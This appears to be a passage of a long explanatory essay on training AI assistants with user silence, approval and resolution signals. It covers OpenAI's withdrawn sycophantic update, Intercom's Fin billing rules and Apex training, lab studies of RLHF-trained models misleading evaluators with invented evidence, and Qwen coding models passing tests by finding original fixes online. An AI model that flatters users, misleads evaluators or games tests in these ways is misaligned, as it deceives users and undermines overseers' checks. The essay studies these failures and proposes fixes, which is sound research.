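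OpenAI released the model anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called the release the wrong decision. OpenAI's other tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. It now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when tests with users look favourable.

Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more readily, while the ChatGPT update made the assistant more likely to continue the conversation. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't consistently shorten or lengthen conversations. Both assistants became warmer and more flattering. The bias towards the end of conversations that Nie and colleagues found may explain these results, since a last exchange contains both farewells and compliments, and training can amplify either.

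When a sycophantic assistant agrees with a mistaken user, she gets a false answer she has no reason to question, much as she would from an assistant that gives confident wrong answers. But OpenAI's accounts concern tone and validation, and don't give factual error rates from before and after the update. They are stronger evidence for the general worry about rewarding approval than for the specific worry about rewarding silence.

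### Would watching for return have helped?

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, it said it had made changes and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It cares whether users leave with their task done, and also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which it would have no reason to do if it simply wanted longer chats.

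But daily return had favoured the version OpenAI withdrew. A longer test might have given a different result, as it did for search engines, though people who enjoy flattery may go on enjoying it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users objected when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day. They were an unusual group and weren't using the withdrawn update, but months of experience hadn't put them off an assistant with a reputation for agreeing too much.

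OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that was also one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, many people had disturbing conversations with ChatGPT during the following months. Some, they reported, came back daily for hours at a time, and for those users a high return rate was part of the problem.

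OpenAI later released GPT-5, which was less validating. Outside psychiatrists judged it safer, but some users disliked it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI trained on return visits, but a business target can influence which version a company releases. Choosing among versions by how often users return favours the same traits as training on return visits would, only more slowly.

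### Did training make errors harder to spot?

The companies' accounts cover tone, complaints and return visits. When silence is rewarded, training might also make wrong answers more convincing, so that users detect a smaller share of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in the laboratory whether this can happen, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers used three rewards:

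- A general reward model for the story questions learned from a public website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.
- A specialised reward model for the same questions learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit.
- For programming, a program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the simple checks that people had used in a pilot study.

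Evaluators then judged answers the models gave before and after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The time limits applied only to this final evaluation, so the models hadn't trained on these hurried judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
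|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward, evaluators declined to approve 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%. If the detection rate in the four-number model fell by that much and nothing else changed, the premium for being correct would shrink by about two fifths.

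The evaluators' comments suggested how this had happened. The models supported wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. The software cut the stories so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward models never saw the story. A model that can't find the right answer, and is scored by a reward model that can't recognise it, has little to gain from anything except a persuasive argument.

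Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would give 50%). When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to 50%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on access to the full story.

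The correction covers only one of the three cases, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so they can't say how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would be. They found that about a third of the problems in the programming task had lost part of their text, but they didn't retrain the programming model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

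Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about standard training, but one disputed feature, the reward model's restricted information, is relevant to silence. When the two teams corresponded, Wen and colleagues defended the restriction as realistic because human judges often can't check everything either. Many chat users have a similar limitation. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug or law is in much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the story.

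Deployed assistants usually have more than a fragment of the relevant text. The closest laboratory equivalent of rewarding user silence would be to give the assistant the full story and hide it from the reward model. In the runs Chandna and colleagues describe, either both had the full story or neither did.

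## What happens when a customer's silence counts as a solved case?

Companies that sell customer-service agents use customers' silence to calculate charges as well as to judge the product. Fin, the agent with the 24-hour silence rule described earlier, answers questions for businesses by chat, email and phone. Its maker, Intercom, had more than 30,000 business customers and had renamed itself Fin by September 2026, when Salesforce (2026) announced that it had bought the company.

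Intercom charges a business $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped" after Fin's last answer, and "assumed" if she leaves without asking for more help.

Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that customers confirm 30–40% of the time when Fin answers, but also that confirmations are 30–40% as common as assumed resolutions. If the second statement is right, silence accounts for 71–77% of all resolutions. If instead 30–40% of all conversations end in a confirmation, silence accounts for roughly 40–55%, given the average resolution rate of 67% that VentureBeat reported a month later.

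### What each rule rewards

For chat and email, the charge depends on how the conversation ends:

| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| Customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| Customer gets an answer and goes quiet | $0.99 |
| Customer gets an answer and leaves in frustration | $0.99 |
| Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a person | nothing |
| Customer asks for a person | nothing |
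| Fin has no answer to give | nothing |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply | nothing |
| Customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the charge |

Intercom charges at most once per conversation, so its billing penalizes hedged answers less than the label in the four-number model, which scored every answer separately. Intercom loses no revenue when a customer asks about a caveat, as long as Fin answers her question and she then leaves.

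Admitting ignorance does worse here than in that model. Intercom earns nothing when Fin says it has no answer, however the customer reacts, but it earns $0.99 for a wrong answer if the customer leaves without objecting. If only revenue mattered, Fin should always attempt an answer, as on the tests that Kalai and colleagues studied.

The rule on clarifying questions is fair to the business, which doesn't pay when a customer leaves after Fin asks one. But it also makes asking riskier for Intercom than guessing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one customer in ten leaves when Fin asks a question, and 5% of the rest later ask for a person. Intercom can then charge for 85.5% of these conversations. Guessing brings in more money if fewer than 14.5% of the customers who get a guess later ask for a person. A customer who only corrects the guess is still in the conversation, so Intercom can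 charge for the next answer.

Intercom also earns more when Fin fails to detect a customer's frustration than when it detects the frustration and hands the customer over to a person. Intercom still sets Fin to hand over frustrated customers by default, and it advises businesses to add their own handover rules.

Some of the smaller rules are harder to defend. A business can have Fin collect details before it passes a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person and then goes quiet without giving the details, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. But when Fin works with other companies' helpdesk software, Intercom counts a conversation as unresolved if the customer has asked for a person.

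Intercom charges $1.99 for each phone call it counts as resolved. A call counts if the caller asks a question and gets at least one answer, and the call then ends "for any reason", which would include a dropped line. If the caller rings back and gets another answer, Intercom can presumably charge again, because the limit is one charge per call.

In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an October 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview with Reid and Intercom's chief executive, the host argues that charging per resolution aligns Intercom's interests with its customers'. The host's company uses Intercom, which had also sponsored the podcast. The argument is reasonable to a point, since a company that charged per message would earn more by prolonging conversations. But Intercom's customers are the businesses. The person with the question doesn't choose the agent or pay for it, and the business may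 not find out that she left unhappy.

### Slower answers, more resolutions

In late 2024, Intercom slowed down some of Fin's answers to see what customers would do (Tabacof, 2025, *Slower Feels Smarter*). It left 90% of conversations alone and added 5 seconds to 4% of them, 10 seconds to 3%, 15 seconds to 2% and 20 seconds to 1%. These shares roughly matched the natural variation in Fin's speed, so that customers wouldn't notice the test.

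The team expected delays to drive customers away. That would lower confirmed resolutions and satisfaction scores but raise assumed resolutions, because a case counts as resolved when the customer leaves after an answer.

The overall resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points, mostly through assumed resolutions. Confirmed resolutions also seemed to rise, by 0.4 points at the longer delays. Customers were no more likely, and perhaps less likely, to answer "no" when Fin asked whether it had helped. Satisfaction scores did not clearly change.

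These results surprised the team, so it ran two more tests. One added delays to Intercom's older Resolution Bot, which was much faster because it didn't use a language model. The other took place after an unrelated change had made Fin 2 seconds faster, and Intercom added the 2 seconds back for one group of conversations. Both tests gave similar results.

Tabacof's preferred explanation is that people think better of a slow reply because it seems more human or seems to have taken more effort. In support, he notes that customers had complained that Fin's emails arrived suspiciously fast, and that confirmed resolutions fell slightly when Intercom showed people detailed updates on what Fin was doing.

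The simpler explanation, that customers left, probably accounts for most of the rise. If the 2 points and the 0.4 points come from the same delay, about four fifths of the increase came from customers who went silent. Tabacof acknowledges in a footnote that a customer may never see an answer that Fin delivers. So someone who closes the window during a 20-second wait can count as resolved without having read the answer.

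Leaving can't directly explain the extra confirmations, because a customer who has left can't click "that helped". But a delay also makes asking again more tedious, so a customer with a half-useful answer may accept it, and even say it helped, to avoid another wait. That would produce the same pattern, and the three tests don't rule it out.

Whichever of these explanations is right, the resolution rate rose even though the answers were no better. Intercom assigned the delays at random, so the slow answers were on average as accurate as the fast ones. At the two million conversations a week that VentureBeat reported in 2026, raising the resolution rate by 2 points would bring in about $39,600 a week. Intercom gave up that kind of gain and kept making Fin faster. By March 2025, the typical wait before an answer began was 7 seconds, 60% below its peak.

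### What trained the Apex models

Until March 2026, Fin's answers came from other companies' models, most recently Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom then switched nearly all English chat and email conversations to its own model, Apex 1.0. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had used reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", which could mean that it rewarded silence, thanks or both. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* credits the company's data on billions of customer-service interactions but doesn't define the reward.

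Reid had given a more detailed account a month earlier, without naming Apex. Intercom built what he called a resolution model to imitate the signal it gets from real users about whether an answer resolved their question. This is a reward model in the sense used earlier, and its prediction is one part of the reward. Other parts measure things like the answer's length and use of bullet points, and some come from other language models acting as judges. Fin AI Group, the company's research team, lists among its techniques a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

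Apex's reward therefore probably combined a prediction of how customers would react with other signals. Reid's description leaves open how much weight that prediction had, and whether the resolution model learned from confirmed resolutions, assumed ones or both. If it learned mainly from assumed resolutions, it would have been predicting whether customers would go silent.

Unlike Cursor, which trains its model live, Intercom trains its answering model on stored data and then tests each candidate on real customers. Reid explained that Intercom can do this because customer service changes from month to month, not from day to day. In these tests, assumed resolutions should rise and confirmed ones must not fall. He said the purpose is to "avoid building a deflection machine", meaning a bot that keeps customers away from staff without helping them.

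This check should catch a model that makes people give up, because customers who give up don't say thanks. It won't catch a wrong answer that the customer believes. Someone who hears that her refund will arrive in five days may well say "great, thanks", even if it will take fifteen. A change unrelated to answer quality can also pass the check. Intercom's delays would have passed, because they raised assumed resolutions without lowering confirmed ones. Intercom now corrects for speed when it compares versions.

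Fin's retrieval model, which finds relevant help articles before Apex writes the answer, learns more directly from customers who say their question was resolved. Training this model on users' reactions is less risky because it only chooses among existing articles, so it can't learn to write more persuasively.

### When resolutions and accuracy rise together

Intercom's later results count against the idea that training on resolutions must make answers less accurate. The table combines figures from VentureBeat with more recent ones from Fin's product page. Hallucinations are statements the model makes up.

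| Model | Compared with | Resolutions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1%, up from 69.6% | 65% fewer |
| Apex 2.0 | Apex 1.0 | 8.6% more confirmed | 16.5% fewer |
| Apex for Procedures (multi-step tasks) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% more confirmed | 37% fewer |

If customers mostly rewarded confident falsehoods, hallucinations should have risen along with resolutions. Intercom also describes Apex 2.0 as asking for clarification instead of guessing, which a simple reward for silence would discourage. Slow answers can't explain the improvement in Apex 1.0 either, because it replied in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest competitor. Based on the delay experiment, that speed should have lowered its resolution rate slightly.

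The results are weaker evidence about silence as a reward on its own. Apex 2.0 had a stronger base model as well as new training data, and the judges in Intercom's reward could have penalised unsupported claims whatever the customers did. Fin also answers from a business's own help articles, so a judge can compare each answer with its source. When a general assistant answers a question about history or medicine, the judge often has no such source.

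Intercom's way of finding hallucinations may also miss some. Reid said that whenever a business reports one, Intercom adds it to a collection it uses to test new models. A business's staff know its prices and policies better than its customers do, so they will catch errors that customers miss. But a false statement that nobody noticed can't enter the collection this way.

A banking product offers similar evidence. Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, reports on a seven-month study by the software company Backbase at a large US financial institution. Backbase had trained its model to refuse when the evidence didn't support an answer. Across 3,297 interactions, the model's resolution rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its specialised knowledge of banking may have produced much of that lead, but refusing to give unsupported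 answers evidently didn't stop it from resolving more queries.

### Businesses that dispute the count

Some businesses have checked Fin's resolutions themselves. One customer posted its results on Intercom's forum (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*). Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 conversations, and Intercom counted 16 as resolved. The customer judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of those 16, which would cut Fin's resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%.

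The customer wanted Intercom to stop assuming that Fin had resolved a case when a staff member replied after it. In the post, the customer argued that staff would hardly write to someone in the same chat except to solve her problem. The objection is sensible because a staff reply is evidence that Fin failed, even if the person seeking help stays silent.

Intercom had told customers at an event that month that it wouldn't charge in such cases. An employee replied to the post that this statement was a mistake. Intercom charges for a resolution if the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help, even when a colleague steps in. The employee apologised and said the company was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. Its current rules still count these cases.

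Forty conversations at one business can't establish a general error rate, and another user reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a forum discussion that began in August, someone who had audited Fin at a business with about 2,000 conversations a month found only "a handful" of false resolutions. In most of those, the auditor thought Fin had given a good answer that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked.

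The two audits may partly reflect different definitions of success. A customer who gets correct instructions but still can't use the product has received an accurate answer without getting her problem solved.

### Customers who come back another way

Intercom cancels a charge only if the customer returns to the same conversation. If she emails the business three days later, phones it or opens a new chat, the original resolution stands. The person who started the forum discussion, who was considering building a product to audit resolutions, asked if anyone had measured how often this happens, and whether it was closer to 2% or 20%. Nobody gave a rate, though the auditor had seen customers abandon Fin and immediately demand a person through another channel.

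One contributor explained how a business could measure this. The business would export the conversations Fin had resolved, match them by customer with its email and phone records, and flag anyone who got in touch again within 72 hours. Staff would then read a sample, because some of those customers would be getting in touch about a new problem.

Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers lead to repeat contacts. It gives $8 as an example of the cost of a case handled by a person. At that price, a customer who gives up on Fin and emails instead costs the business $8.99, including $0.99 that goes to Intercom. The business has good reason to look for these customers, but Intercom can't see them if they return through software it doesn't run. A resolution model trained on Intercom's logs would be trained to count these cases as successes.

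A customer who never returns may have a problem she hasn't discovered yet. Fin can now carry out some tasks, such as issuing refunds. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that a customer may leave happy after reading that her refund is on its way, whether or not the refund went through. The business has to check its payment records to find out if it did.

### Adding a check after the silence

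Other companies sell similar products under similar rules. SparrowDesk (2026) also divides resolutions into confirmed and assumed, but a customer's thanks count as confirmation only if the conversation then stays quiet for 24 hours. The wait excludes customers who write "thanks", try the advice and come back an hour later because it didn't work.

Zendesk, one of Intercom's larger rivals, counts a case as resolved only after 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation. Rules first check that the customer made a genuine request and that the agent handled it from start to finish. An AI system then reads the whole conversation to judge whether the agent solved the problem. If a customer leaves after an irrelevant answer, Zendesk should therefore not count the case as resolved, but Intercom would unless Fin had detected her frustration.

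Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* criticises other platforms for counting three kinds of case:

- A customer reports a double charge, the bot replies that it will look into it, and the chat times out.
- A customer asks to cancel a flight for a refund, and the bot tells her only that she can manage bookings in her account settings.
- A shop's bot offers help to someone who never responds.

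Intercom's rules don't count the unanswered offer as solved, and they probably don't count the double-charge case either, because a promise to look into something isn't an answer. They would allow Intercom to charge for the flight case if the customer said nothing more.

Despite Zendesk's longer wait, Zendesk and Intercom end up with the same count if a customer returns to the same conversation after 48 hours. Zendesk won't yet have counted a resolution, and Intercom will cancel the one it counted. The longer wait would matter for training, though, if a developer collected labels after 24 hours and never corrected them.

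Zendesk's evaluation should keep some conversations that customers left without getting help from counting as solved, but it has to judge them from the conversation, which Potts and Sudhof's AI annotators couldn't do reliably for walkaways. Judging whether an answer addressed the request may be easier, but the evaluator would still need the payment records to determine whether a customer who was told her refund was on its way ever received it.

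## Can the signal be repaired?

A no-follow-up label penalises caveats that lead to questions and rewards errors that nobody notices. Zendesk waits for silence and then has a second judge review the conversation. Researchers have tried or proposed several other repairs, some of which interpret users' behaviour more carefully, while others add information that users didn't have.

### Leaving silence unlabelled

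The simplest repair is to leave silence unlabelled and learn only from what users write next. In the four-number model, suppose software can tell complaints from other follow-ups, and the developer penalises only complaints. Of 100 confident answers, 30 are wrong, and users notice 6 of those errors and complain about 3.6 on average. Of 100 hedged answers, 10 are wrong, and users notice 5 and complain about 3. The hedged style now scores slightly better because harmless questions no longer count against it. But the confident style gets only a fifth more complaints despite making three times as many errors.

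Software also has to find the complaints. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. The model found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

They also trained two small language models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid ones that users had complained about. On WildBench, a test of long, complex requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which collection of chats it learned from. Mistral-7B, which started much lower, improved with both collections, though only slightly with one.

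Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Complaints can be unfair in the same way. When Peng and colleagues built their four-level reward model, they found that users often reacted badly to correct refusals. They used a language model to find and correct these cases, which changed 572 of about 186,000 labels. The smaller of their two reward models scored a correct refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, however, the corrections reduced how often the reward model scored a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97% to 72%.

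The finished reward model is good evidence that users' reactions contain some information about accuracy. Its larger version scored 69.7% on the hard setting of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and choose the factually better answer. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest their model did better because people complain about long, wrong answers. Some of the lead may come from the newer language model they started with.

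### When clear reactions are scarce

Kongsilp tested what happens when a model keeps learning this way for weeks. A small model shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge, a separate model, saw the user's request and reaction but not the purchase.

An early version of the judge mistook it for approval when simulated shoppers gave up politely. One shopper, for whom the model had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave this the top score. In three of the five runs, the model almost stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such reactions on the first night.

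The next version scored a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result. With this change, the judge misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by runs that learned from the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after the judge misread a single give-up as success.

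The four good runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about as low as runs in which the model judged its own work. Few of the four runs' lessons were wrong, but they had only about two a day, compared with 20 for runs that learned from the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the true-outcome runs to two lessons a day.

The simulated shoppers always knew whether they had got the right product. In a second experiment, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see the database that recorded what it had done. The judge identified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. In a check before training began, the judge found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks and only 6% of completed ones. In some airline tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse the request,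 which may explain why so few customers approved when it completed the task correctly.

The larger of the two models tested went from solving 23% of the exam tasks to solving 4%. Runs that learned from the true outcome also fell, to 13%, so bad labels probably don't explain the whole decline. There were only three runs per condition, but the comparison between the store and the customer-service tasks supports the four-number model's main prediction, that a careful reader of reactions can learn from users who see the outcome but is easily misled by users who don't.

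### Using what the complaint says

A user who writes "I wanted the number of orders, not the total" is complaining, but she is also saying what to change. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained the two small models on the new answers.

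| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. This may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

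Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, got better results by filtering the rewrites. They found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried a request again and included some feedback. The researchers had a model rewrite its earlier answer using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They kept a rewrite only if a conventional reward model scored it at least as high as the original, and they applied a second filter for overall quality.

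Filtering accounted for most of the gain. Training with filtering improved scores by 23.4 points on a test built from real users' conversations and 17.7 points on standard tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The method used users' corrections to identify what to change, but it needed another judge to decide whether the change was an improvement.

Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% in an experiment with simulated users. These users commented on 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Human annotators had already found the errors, so the detection rate was 100% by design. The result shows that a model can learn a lot from being told where it went wrong, but real users would first have to notice the errors themselves.

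### Learning from hindsight, step by step

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-ups without a reward model or a rewritten answer. Their method compares the answer a model gave with how likely the same model would have been to give it if it had known what the user would say next. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the method scores each token separately:

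1. The model reads the conversation so far, $x$.
2. It writes an answer, $y$, and the software records the probability it gave to each token $y_i$.
3. The user sends another message, $o$. If she doesn't, the model learns nothing from this answer.
4. The software gives the same model the conversation again, this time with $o$ added as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software only measures how likely each token of the old one has become.
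5. It calculates each token's score, written $A_i$, from the two probabilities:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

6. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely in future and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a token, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. In the spreadsheet example, suppose the model gave the token "SUM" a probability of 0.40. Given the user's complaint that they wanted a count, the probability drops to 0.10. The token's score is $\log(0.10/0.40)$, or about −1.39, so training makes the model less likely to add up orders when someone asks how many there are. Tokens unrelated to the complaint keep about the same probability, so training barely changes them.

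The researchers started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for feedback. They dropped the 6,000 with only one exchange, because those had no follow-up. Training on the rest improved the model Qwen3-8B on every main test. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a knowledge test rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%.

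When users changed the subject, the scores were usually close to zero, so the model learned little. But Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw weakly positive scores, particularly for tokens the model had been unsure about. Training on those scores would make the model slightly more confident in an answer merely because the user had moved on, which is a weak form of the "silence is good" rule. These observations come from a small set of example conversations, so it isn't clear how much the effect matters in practice.

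The method also depends on the user being right. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and that follow-ups could reward evasive or misleading answers. A user who wrongly disputes a correct answer might also teach the model her mistake.

### Counting behaviour only after a check

A developer who can check answers, for example by running tests on code, can combine the result with users' behaviour. Let $u$ be 1 if the user stays silent and $c$ be 1 if the answer passes the check. A weighted sum adds the two, for example as $0.6u+0.4c$. A gate multiplies them, so that silence counts only if the answer passes. (Han and colleagues at Meta proposed a related idea for heart reactions, conditioning them on helpfulness.)

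The table applies these rules to the confident and hedged styles from the four-number model, assuming that the check never makes a mistake.

| Rule | Confident wrong answer | Hedged correct answer | Confident average | Hedged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone, $u$ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.870 | 0.685 |
| Weighted sum, $0.6u+0.4c$ | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.802 | 0.771 |
| Gate, $c\,u$ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
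| Gate with a base reward, $c\,(0.5+0.5u)$ | 0 | 0.85 | 0.665 | 0.765 |

The weighted sum rewards a hedged correct answer more than a confident wrong one, but the confident style still has the higher average reward. This happens whenever silence carries more than about 52% of the weight, because wrong answers in that style also receive the reward for silence.

The simple gate gives wrong answers no reward, but the two styles still only earn equal reward. A correct hedged answer loses its reward whenever the user asks about the caveat. The last rule fixes this by giving every correct answer half the reward, whatever the user does.

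Both gates also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. This creates the same incentive to guess as the one Kalai and colleagues found in tests. A developer could instead give admissions of ignorance a fixed reward. If that reward were 0.5 under the last rule, which gives a confident correct answer 0.95, a confident guess would have a higher expected reward only if it were more than about 53% likely to be right.

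Even real checks, such as tests, can be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team trains coding models with several kinds of reward, including tests and user feedback. Some models passed tests without solving the problem properly, for example by finding the original fix online. They did this on 28.6% of tasks across three versions of SWE-bench, which measures how well models repair real software. After the team added a judge of task quality and monitored how the model reached its answer, the rate of illegitimate solutions fell to 0.6% and the rate of legitimate ones rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

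For everyday programming work, the team used feedback from the company's senior engineers. A language model labelled about 536,000 exchanges, recording the engineer's reaction separately from whether that reaction was fair. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training then pushed the coding model towards answers that drew positive reactions and away from those that drew negative ones.

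Compared with imitating all the answers, this raised the share of problems solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on one version of SWE-bench and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal test. This is some of the best evidence that user feedback can improve correctness, and the feedback came from expert users who could run the code.

The model was also still trained to imitate answers that drew neutral reactions. If an engineer missed a bug and moved on to the next task, the model could learn to write that bug. A gate would address this, but *The Verification Horizon* applies tests and user feedback to different kinds of task, so its results don't show how a gate would compare with a weighted sum.

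### Correcting for who stays silent

Users who react differ from users who don't. Statisticians often correct for this kind of gap with *inverse-propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to reactions from people who rarely react. The estimated share of good answers is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i\,Y_i}{e(x_i)}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $R_i$ is 1 if the user reacted, and $Y_i$ is 1 for approval and 0 for a complaint. The propensity $e(x_i)$ is the chance that a user reacts, given what the log records about the conversation, such as its topic.

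Suppose an assistant answers 100 coding questions and 100 small-talk messages, and pleases 60 of the coding users and 90 of the small-talk users. Half of the coding users react, but only a tenth of the small-talk users do. The log then contains 39 approvals and 21 complaints, for an estimate that 65% of users were pleased. The formula counts each coding approval twice and each small-talk approval ten times, which gives the correct share, (30 × 2 + 9 × 10) / 200, or 75%.

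This works if every user has some chance of reacting, and if pleased and displeased users with the same logged details are equally likely to react. The second condition often fails because displeased users tend to react more. A developer could try to estimate separately how likely displeased users are to react, but the log doesn't show which of the silent users were displeased.

Even perfect propensity estimates wouldn't solve the main problem. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 factual questions, each from a different user, and gets 700 right. Users notice 60 of the 300 errors. Half of those 60 users complain, and a tenth of the other 940 say thanks. This produces 30 complaints and 94 approvals, for an approval rate of 76%. That is fairly close to the true 70%, but only because users who notice errors react so much more often than the others.

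Now suppose the developer knows each user's exact chance of reacting. The formula then counts every approval ten times, which raises the estimate to 94%. That is the correct share of users who saw nothing wrong, but it is further from the truth than the earlier estimate. Weighting lets each user who reacted stand in for similar users who didn't. Users who miss an error can't complain about it, so no one in the log can stand in for the 240 users who believed a false answer.

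### Checking a sample, or asking again later

A developer could instead randomly sample conversations that ended without a follow-up and have someone check whether the answers were right. Google's researchers did something similar when they separated good abandonment from bad, but they didn't check accuracy.

A small audit can show how often answers that end in silence are wrong. In the four-number model, 72% of the confident answers that end in silence are correct, compared with 92% of the hedged ones. By a standard rule of thumb, checking about 60 silent conversations in each style would be enough to detect that difference. To measure an overall failure rate of about 14%, which the March version of Potts and Sudhof's study implies for conversations without a complaint, a developer would need about 400 conversations for a margin of error of 3 or 4 percentage points.

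Auditors have to sample conversations at random. If they check only the suspicious-looking ones, they will miss false answers that look fine. They also need a way to find the truth, such as expert knowledge or payment records. AI auditors would be cheaper, but the models in Potts and Sudhof's study agreed only moderately about which answers contained factual errors.

Turning an audit into a reward is harder. A few hundred checked conversations can show a developer how far to trust a lack of follow-up in each subject, but a reward model usually learns from many thousands of labels. The developer could train another model on the auditors' judgements and use it to label the remaining conversations. That model would need to recognise errors from the text, which is difficult for the same reason that users miss them.

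Another option is to ask users again once they know how things turned out. This would address the problem described in *RLHS*, that people often rate advice before they have acted on it. Kongsilp instead suggests watching what people do, since a product return or a cancelled booking can reveal that the agent failed even though the customer politely thanked it. He hasn't tested this, and notes that such signals arrive late and have biases of their own.

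Like retention, later feedback can reflect only the errors that users discover. Someone who learns the wrong date for a treaty may never find out, and would still rate the answer as good in a survey a month later. People who reply to such surveys may also differ from those who ignore them, which brings back the problem that weighting tries to solve.

### Simulated users

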